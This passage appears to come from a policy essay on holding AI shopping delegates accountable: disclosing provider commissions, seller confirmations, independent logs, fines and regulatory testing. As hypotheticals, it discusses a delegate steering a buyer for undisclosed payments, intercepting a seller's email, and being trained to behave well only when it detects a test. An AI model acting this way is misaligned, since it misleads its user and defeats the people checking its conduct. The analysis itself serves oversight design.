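A broker knows who pays him, but a delegate may have no information about its provider's contracts. The entry for the dealer's $150 payment should therefore come from the provider's accounts. This is easy for a fee on each sale but harder for benefits that do not depend on a single sale, such as an annual partnership or access to customers' data. Rule 10b-10 is a partial model, because its definition of payment for order flow includes benefits other than cash.

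Human advisers in the coin-jar experiments exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest, perhaps because disclosure eased their guilt. That explanation may not apply to a model, but it could apply to the people who write its instructions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough, because a user also needs the time and skill to judge a conflict and an alternative to switch to. The woman can see the $150 on her form, but she can't tell whether it is the reason she never heard about the $10,700 car. A ban on harmful steering would protect her better, though the $150 entry would give an investigator a lead.

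### Confirmation from the seller

Online sellers commonly send order confirmations, so a buyer often gets a second record of a delegate's purchase for free. The dealer's email would show the $350 fee and the lack of a warranty. It would be more useful if it were signed and arrived before she paid. The dealer has some reason to send it, since a customer who wrongly expects a warranty could cause trouble later, but he has no reason to tell her that he would have accepted $11,100.

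The record must also reach the user without passing through the delegate. Many people may let a delegate manage their email, and it could archive a dealer's message before they see it. Russell Wasendorf kept his fraud going by intercepting letters that his regulator meant for the bank. A text message or a notice in a banking app would be safer, as long as the delegate does not control those too.

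If the same provider runs both the buyer's and the dealer's delegates, the two records may not be independent. Madoff's customers also had several documents that agreed with one another, but all of them came from his firm.

Sellers may not know that they are dealing with a delegate. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a delegate currently logs in with details its user shared, so the seller sees only the user and cannot refuse a request that exceeds her instructions. They recommend digital credentials that identify the user, the company running the delegate and the scope of its authority. When bargaining, however, a dealer who saw that a credential authorised spending of up to $11,500 would know exactly how much to ask for. It would be better if he could check only whether the delegate had authority for the price they had agreed.

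### Retained logs

A broker has to create and file records, while the software that carries a delegate's messages can save them automatically. But Cheong and colleagues caution that existing logs are meant for debugging and are not detailed enough for legal accountability. They propose recording which company shaped the system at each stage and when a provider's rules or incentives overrode the user's goals.

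The log should contain the messages and actions themselves. A model's written reasoning and notes are weaker evidence, as the game with the books, hats and ball showed.

A log that only the provider holds is not an independent record. The provider could send the user a copy after each deal, so that anyone comparing the two could see later changes. This would cost the provider little, but it would not reveal messages that were missing from the log from the start. An investigator would still need the dealer's copy to find those.

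### Sanctions

If 100,000 people buy cars through the same delegate and dealers pay the provider $150 each time, the provider earns $15 million. If each buyer overpays by $500, the buyers lose $50 million in total, but hardly any of them would hire a lawyer over $500, even if they found out. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude for similar reasons that private lawsuits would not be enough, so they also want providers to report serious incidents to the FTC.

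A fine would have to reflect the provider's total gain. If that gain is $15 million, a $30 million fine deters the provider only when the chance of having to pay is above 50%, by the same calculation as for the listing broker.

A regulator may be able to detect misconduct more often in a delegate than in a human agent. It could give the delegate 1,000 identical shopping tasks, have dealers pay commission in half of them, and compare the results. The same test would not work on an estate agent, who would soon notice that the houses were identical. The delegate's tests would have to look like ordinary use, or a provider could train it to behave well only when it detects a test.

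It would still be hard to prove which company is responsible. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain harms and shifting the burden of proof to companies that control the evidence. They cite the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help people who lack information.

The closest equivalent to a licence would be the registry in Warner's draft, where the FTC would list trusted providers that meet basic privacy and security standards. Removal from it might hurt a provider more than a fine, but a regulator could hesitate to remove one with millions of users. An order to fix the delegate may be more practical. Suspending one lawyer does not directly change how other lawyers behave, but a correction to a delegate can reach every user at once, as can a faulty update.

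### Too many notices, privacy and cost

Users who receive a form for every small purchase will soon approve the forms without reading them. The approvals would give the provider a defence without protecting anyone. Desai and Riedl note that confirming every action could frustrate users and defeat the purpose of an autonomous delegate. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require consent only for certain high-stakes actions.

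Securities rules allow quarterly statements for small monthly investments, and a similar compromise could work for AI delegates. A delegate could ask for approval before buying a car but report groceries in a monthly list. It would probably still buy a $31 order of eggs without asking, but the user would see the purchase on the list and could set a lower limit for spending without approval.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. The woman's log might include her income, her spending limit and the medical appointments she needs the car for. The provider could keep the offers and approvals for several years and delete most of the rest sooner. But deleting the delegate's messages would destroy the evidence that it revealed her limit. She could keep a full copy herself while the provider kept a shorter one.

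The form should be cheap. SEC staff estimated that an electronic trade confirmation costs 40 cents, which would be trivial on an $11,550 car but more than 1% of the price of the eggs. A delegate's confirmation might cost less, because the data are already in the log and the provider can use the same software for every customer. Secure storage, outside testing and persuading sellers to send their offers as standard data would cost more. Large dealers might send standard data if enough of their customers used delegates. Someone selling a single car will probably still describe it in a few sentences, and a model will have to work out whether the offer includes a warranty.
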